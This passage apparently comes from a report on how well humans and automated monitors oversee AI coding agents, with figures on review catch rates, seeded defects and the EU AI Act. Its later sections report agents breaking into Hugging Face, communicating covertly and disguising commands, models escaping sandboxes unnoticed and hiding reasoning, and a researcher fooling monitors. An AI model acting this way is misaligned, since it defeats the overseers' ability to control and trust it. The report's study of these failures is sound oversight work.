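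The choice of seeds can also determine the score. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI reviewers examined short functions, each with one planted bug. Some of the bugs broke a business rule that the code did not reveal. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug. The arithmetic alone was enough for the reviewers to spot a flat tax rate where there should have been brackets. But when a function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points, the reviewers criticized something else and called the method correct in all five reviews. A colleague who plants only arithmetic slips will therefore learn little about whether Amelia notices when code breaks a business rule.

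Old bugs from the project's own history make better seeds. Bugs can also be generated. *WitnessGym* (2026) injects bugs into real projects and keeps those for which it has a working demonstration of the fault. In blinded comparisons, these bugs were hard to tell apart from historical ones. But they were built to test coding agents, and a bug that looks real may still be easier for a person to find than a real one.

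People may also react differently to seeded bugs and natural ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), beginning students wrote programs with an AI assistant in 2,636 sessions, and researchers seeded bugs in some of the AI's code. The students more often responded to seeded bugs by inspecting and repairing the code, and to natural bugs by working on their description of the task. Seeded bugs can therefore encourage people to check code, but people's success with them doesn't show how they handle a misunderstood task.

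Two reviewers can estimate what they both missed without any seeds. Suppose Amelia and a colleague review the same large change separately. She finds 12 faults, he finds 10, and eight are the same. He found eight of her 12, or two-thirds. If he also found two-thirds of all the faults, his 10 imply a total of 15. In general:

estimated total = (faults found by A × faults found by B) / faults found by both

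The two inspectors found 14 defects between them, so about one is left. This calculation comes from biology, where researchers mark and release captured animals, then count how many of them they catch again. Researchers first applied it to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains that the estimate can help a team decide whether to inspect the code again.

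The estimate is right only if the reviewers work independently, all faults are about equally easy to find, and both reviewers agree on what counts as the same fault. If the change also contains ten subtle faults that neither reviewer could find, their counts remain 12, 10 and eight, and the estimate remains 15, but the true total is 25. The estimate can also be too high. If Amelia mainly checks security and her colleague mainly checks the screens, they may find only two faults in common, and the estimate rises to 60.

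Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) noted that few studies had compared such predictions with the number of defects that actually remained.

A second AI reading is an especially poor substitute for an independent colleague. *Context Engineering* (2026) calculates that two independent tools that each catch 55% of defects would together catch about 80%. But in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), one AI reading caught 10.7% of the programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones, and eight readings together caught 30%. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60%. Because the readings kept missing the same programs, an estimate based on the overlap between two of them would greatly understate how many defects remained. The eight readings also wrongly flagged 16% of the correct programs.

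Few developers have a second review to compare with their own. Only 21% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed relied on another developer to review agents' code. Amelia could still ask a colleague to review one large change a month without seeing her comments.

### Inserted targets and what they improve

Airports have measured people this way the longest. Their systems insert images of guns, bombs and knives into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener reports them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners over four years.

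Screeners' scores on the inserted images predicted how well they found real objects. The airport also sent testers through security with prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found 79% of the items. When a screener's score on the images was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were about 1.5 times as high. But screeners caught a larger share of the inserted images than of the real items, so someone who scores 90% on the images would probably find less than 90% of real threats. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. A code reviewer's score on seeded defects could overstate their ability to find real ones in the same way.

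They also found that it takes about 100 images per person to tell better screeners from worse ones with even moderate reliability. They recommend using more, about 200 on average in their data, before a score has consequences for anyone. If Amelia catches 12 of 20 seeds and a colleague catches 15, the difference could easily be chance, so a manager should not use it to rank them.

Screeners' scores rose over the four years, but that may be because they had become familiar with the images. Experiments give a better idea of whether inserted targets improve detection. In one letter-search experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students found 68.0% of the 30 real targets when they searched 150 ordinary displays, and 75.6%, or about two more targets, when 50 extra displays with inserted targets were added. Students in another experiment got no better at finding a kind of target that never appeared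 in the extra displays, so seeds about missing refunds probably won't help supervisors much in spotting commands that delete data.

False alarms did not increase in those experiments, but the targets were clear letters. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) used blurred spots that resembled tumours. It compared having two people check each image with having one person check it and use the time saved for extra images that always contained a target. With the extra images, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were about equally good at telling targets from non-targets. Like the blurred spots, faults in code are often open to interpretation, so a reviewer who gets many seeded faults may start to reject sound code.

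Feedback after every decision may even do harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies in which such feedback made people more reluctant to report rare targets. Most of the feedback confirmed that no target was present, so people came to expect that there usually wouldn't be one. Amelia should therefore get feedback on the seeds she missed, not a reassuring message after each clean pull request.

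Clinical laboratories also have to analyse samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside samples from real patients. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites this practice in proposing a detection score for people who review AI agents' research work. No published trial seems to have measured whether hidden checks like these make professional developers better at reviewing agents' code.

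### Accountability and making a judgement first

Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful in general. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. Adding a developer's name to an approval takes almost no effort, but the pilots' results suggest it may not change much for people who already have professional responsibilities.

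Another method is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts the habit of accepting whatever answer appears. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 199 people by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Explanations did not reduce overreliance on AI in that experiment, but methods like this one did, although some overreliance remained.

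The benefit of cognitive forcing methods depends on the task and the person. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations. They worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy thinking hard. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the methods that reduced overreliance most also tended to frustrate people most.

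These experiments did not involve coding agents. For code review, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests asking reviewers to name the failure they expect before they see the test results. It warns that experienced reviewers may learn to fill a required box with meaningless text, and that adding a step without extending an impossible deadline can leave less time to think about the riskiest changes.

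A better display may raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An organisation that asked reviewers only whether they liked the interface would probably have judged it a success. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* points out that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks, so it is uncertain how much any of these methods would help in everyday work.

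### When testing is worth its cost

Some of these experiments would take a busy supervisor more time than they save. If agents double Amelia's output, she loses the equivalent of four and a half days of work with agents by going nine days without them. If they raise it by only a fifth, she loses less, but nine days is too short to detect the difference. In either case, the experiment wastes her time if she would keep using agents whatever the result.

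Testing with seeded defects takes less time, because Amelia reviews most of the code anyway. If a colleague needs ten minutes to plant and record each of 20 seeds, the test takes a little over three hours of the colleague's time. It saves time overall if it leads her to catch one more fault that would have taken half a day to repair. But knowing her score may not make her a better reviewer, so she should decide beforehand what she will do if it is low, such as run one agent fewer or have someone else review changes to payments.

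A small sample is enough when the result is far from what the supervisor believed. If Amelia thinks she catches 80% of faults but finds only one of five planted faults, she can stop testing, because someone who catches 80% would do that badly less than 1% of the time. Ten forecasts are enough to reveal a consistent bias, because each is compared with the result for the same task, so differences in task length don't matter. A small sample may also be enough when a mistake is easy to undo. Amelia can try two agents instead of three for a week and go back if she doesn't like the result.

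It takes far more evidence to show that a reviewer is reliable. Even if Amelia caught all 20 seeded faults, the 95% interval for her detection rate would extend down to about 84%, so she could still be missing one fault in six. She would have to catch more than 70 in a row to rule out missing one in 20. Even one miss in 20 is too many for a command that could delete a shared database, and the time is better spent making sure that no agent can run it.

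## Deciding how much to rely on a human overseer of many agents

Many organisations have a person approve an agent's work and count that approval as a safeguard. How much protection it gives depends on how much of the work the reviewer sees, how often the reviewer detects a fault in it, and whether the reviewer can still stop the fault from doing harm. An organisation can measure each of these separately.

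### How many faults human review catches

For any group of changes or actions, the share of faults that a person keeps from doing harm is:

share prevented = share seen × share detected × share stopped in time

In code review the last factor is close to one, because code normally reaches users only after someone has approved it. The result therefore depends on the first two factors. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 68% of pull requests received some kind of human review in April 2026. Only 21% received a substantive review, meaning one with a written comment, so about 47% were approved without one.

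Nobody measured how many faults these reviews caught. Suppose that a substantive review catches 60% of the faults in a change, a silent approval catches 10%, and faults are spread evenly across all changes:

0.21 × 60% + 0.47 × 10% = 12.6% + 4.7% ≈ 17%

About five faults in six would get past the reviewers. Both catch rates are assumptions, and the result moves with them.

| Substantive review catches | Silent approval catches | All human review catches |
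|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 17% |
| 40% | 10% | 13% |
| 90% | 10% | 24% |
| 60% | 0% | 13% |
| 60% | 30% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 68% |

The 40% row is close to the result of Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, in which participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects. Raising the share of defects caught in careful reviews to 90% helps less than raising it to 30% in silent approvals, because there are more than twice as many silent approvals. Even perfect reviewers would miss defects in the 32% of changes that no person looks at.

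At the same catch rates, human review would have caught about 28% of faults in early 2025, when people reviewed a larger share of the code. The company has since tripled its pull requests. If each one contains as many faults as before, about 3.6 times as many faults now get past the reviewers. Yet reverts per developer rose to only an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times theirs. Agents may make fewer mistakes per change, other checks may catch them, or reverts may be a poor measure of faults.

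The assumption that faults are spread evenly is also doubtful. If the 21% of changes that reviewers comment on contain half of all the faults, human review catches 33%. If reviewers comment mostly on small, safe changes that contain a tenth of the faults, it catches 11%. An organisation can therefore catch many more faults by deciding which changes need a careful reading, even if nobody becomes a better reviewer.

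The last factor matters most for commands that agents run while they work. Suppose a colleague of Amelia's reads all the agents' logs every morning and recognises nine dangerous commands in ten. If an agent copied a password into a public file the previous afternoon, he will probably notice, and he may be able to change the password before anyone uses it. If an agent deleted a database, he is just as likely to notice, but too late to prevent the loss.

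### The argument that approval gives false assurance

In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the monitoring that automation leaves to people is hard. Organisations often install a computer because it makes decisions faster or better than the operator, so the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Operators also lose the skills they would need to take over, because they no longer practise them.

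In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the overseeing expected of them. Green argues that the policies also do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight will work and to submit the system to democratic review before using it, rather than simply removing the person.

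Human review can increase the number of faults that reach users if managers overestimate it and neglect other checks. Suppose automated tests catch 50 of every 100 faults and human reviewers catch 17% of the rest, so about 41 reach users. The managers believe the reviewers catch most faults, so they let the tests fall out of date until the tests catch only 30. About 58 faults then reach users, compared with 50 if there were no human review but the tests were kept up to date.

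The best evidence for this position from coding agents is Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, in which most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The flight-simulator experiments also support it. But most of the people in these experiments were doing jobs that nobody had designed around checking, so the results can't rule out that better arrangements would work. Reviews that catch only 17% of faults are still worth doing if they take little time and nobody relaxes the other checks. A reviewer may also know facts that no test contains, such as that two colleagues use the same database.

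### Designing the job as aviation does

Many human-factors specialists would say that people can supervise automation well when the workload, displays and training suit the task. Bainbridge partly agreed. She thought operators of the most reliable automated systems might need the most training, because they get so little practice at stepping in.

Aviation is the usual model for relying on human overseers. When a controller would otherwise have too many aircraft to follow, air traffic managers split the airspace between two controllers or hold flights back. Airline pilots regularly rehearse engine failures and other rare emergencies in simulators. US rules ban non-essential tasks and conversation in an airliner's cockpit during takeoff, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet.

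The equivalent for Amelia would be to limit how many agents she supervises by how much code she can review, since the usual fan-out calculation can leave review out. Her permission requests would show what a command will change. She would also practice finding defects planted in code, and have hours for review when nobody expects her to answer agents' questions.

Some evidence suggests that such measures help. Airports limit what screeners have to do and keep testing them with inserted images, and screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues found 79% of the prohibited items that testers carried. In the ParallelPilot test, a better display made developers feel much more able to notice when an agent needed them. Commercial flying is also very safe, but aircraft and engines have improved alongside supervision, so its safety record can't show how much supervision contributed.

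However, good design is hard to recognise in advance. One of the scheduling aids that Cummings and Mitchell tested distracted operators from their drones, and experienced pilots in a simulator shut down an engine because of a false fire message. Aviation's methods are also slow and expensive. An airline can train pilots for an aircraft that will hardly change for years, while a developer may get a new coding agent every few months.

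Aviation also protects air traffic controllers by delaying flights, but a software company with an output target may not accept the equivalent delay. At the company studied by He and colleagues, pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

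### The Hugging Face break-in

Better displays and training stop helping once there are more agents than a person can follow. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The incident shows how much more agents can do than a human observer can follow. It doesn't show how often ordinary coding agents misbehave, because these agents were not writing software for a supervisor and the tests ran without some of the usual safeguards.

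OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of almost ten a minute. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Most were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens. At the reading speed given earlier, about five tokens a second, an adult needs about 56 hours to read one million tokens. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, one person would need about 36 years of full-time work to read them all.

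The investigators had to have AI agents do most of the reading, and the agents made errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. Even a complete reading would have missed things, because in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran. All the cases METR found were small and easy to spot.

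OpenAI's staff did not step in until the attack was over. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and that a monitoring tool had raised an alert as early as 27 June. The attack began on 11 July, and the agents' activity had died down by the end of 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the break-in with their own agents on 20 July. The tools detected some of what was going wrong, but an alert prevents harm only if someone understands it and acts in time.

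OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, though the company was testing its own system with hindsight. In its report, OpenAI also recommends several independent controls for each security objective and warns against assuming that any single one is fully robust.

### Letting automated checkers take most of the load

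The scale of such incidents is the main reason to let software read everything and send people only the exceptions. AI companies already work largely this way. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of agents that developers use internally. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes a system in which a model reads the full record of each agent session and assigns it a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. The system alerts staff to anything that looks wrong. It covers far more than people could read, but because it reviews sessions after they end, it can't prevent damage that takes an agent only a second to do.

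Anthropic used a similar approach to look for cases where its Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of these would need about 77 working years. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

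But Anthropic had found one of those four only by luck. An earlier AI-run search covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set from tests with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained an incident from January. A better detector would not have helped, because automated checkers, like human reviewers, can only catch problems in the material they examine.

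The only direct comparison between people and software in the evidence on coding agents favours the software. In Anthropic's permission experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers refused 13.6%. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied, but nobody seems to have measured how many faults they caught in the finished code. If they caught half of the faults in the code they read, they would have caught 42% of all faults, compared with 17% for people.

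People and the AI reviewer together find 42% of the faults if people find only those the AI also finds, 52% if the two find faults independently, and 59% if they never find the same fault. People therefore add most when they look for faults the AI tends to miss.

Leaving people to review only the exceptions can also recreate the problem of rare targets. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and the checker flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones. A person then receives about 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them real. After a few hundred false alarms, most people will start to dismiss alerts without reading them. If the checker flags only 0.01% of the harmless actions, the person gets about 19 alerts, and nearly half are real. The false-alarm rate therefore matters as much as the detection rate for an organisation that plans to rely on people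 to judge the exceptions.

The main doubt about automated checkers is whether they will keep working as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

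One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read. The Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes how AISI tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

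AISI also instructed models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. AISI tested a pre-release version without its normal safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

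People can defeat monitors too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of METR's researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. AISI's newer result matters here because a model that needs to write down less of its plan leaves less evidence for a monitor to find.

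A monitor may also be unreliable in the same way as the agent it watches. Developers often build monitors from their own models. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, even though instances of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have detected one.

The case for automated checkers rests on how much they can read and on a few tests by the companies that built them. They are better than a tired person at reviewing a thousand logs, but an organisation should also limit the damage that an undetected mistake can do. AISI did this after agents in one of its tests acted against real people's systems in ways it had not intended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it restricted the agents' internet access and redesigned the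 tests, as well as adding live monitoring.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require effective human oversight of some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers (the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The system must enable those people to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

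- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Under another article of the Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

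Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. The category also includes AI in some products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Writing software is not in itself a listed use, so Article 14 would not normally cover the agents working on Amelia's support portal. If her company sold an AI system that ranks job applicants, Article 14 would apply to that system and the people who oversee it, but not to her review of its code.

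As of December 2026, these obligations do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them. The new dates are December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Article 14 requires more than a person who clicks "approve", and its requirements about understanding, overriding and stopping the system are close to the aviation approach. But it sets no minimum for the share of faults an overseer has to catch, and the part about automation bias may achieve little. In the experiments by Skitka's group, explaining the bias to students helped only partly. A company could make every overseer aware of automation bias and still have overseers who miss most faults, so it would have to measure how many they catch.

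### Questions to answer before counting an approval as a safeguard

1. Which changes and actions does no person look at? The number of approvals doesn't answer this. The organisation needs a list of everything the agents did, including what went through automatically.
2. How many seeded defects did this person catch in an ordinary week, and were they the kind of fault that the approval is supposed to prevent? Until there is a measurement, the organisation should see whether its plans still work if the answer is 10%.
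3. How long after an action does the person see it, and can anyone still undo it by then?
4. Can the person stop every agent without asking for permission, and have they practised doing it? An untested stop procedure may fail, or take an hour when the person has a minute.
5. Is there enough time for the reviews? If the agents produce 100 changes a week and each needs 20 minutes, that is 33 hours of review. Someone with ten hours available will have to skim or skip most of them.
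6. What happens to a person who refuses? If managers judge developers by merged pull requests, a developer who sends back a doubtful change loses credit for it.
7. If an automated checker reads the work first, what does it miss, how many of its alerts are false, and who would notice if it stopped running?
8. What would happen if the person approved everything for a month? If that could destroy data that nobody can restore, the organisation should take the agents' access away or make the action reversible, however well the person scored on the seeded defects.
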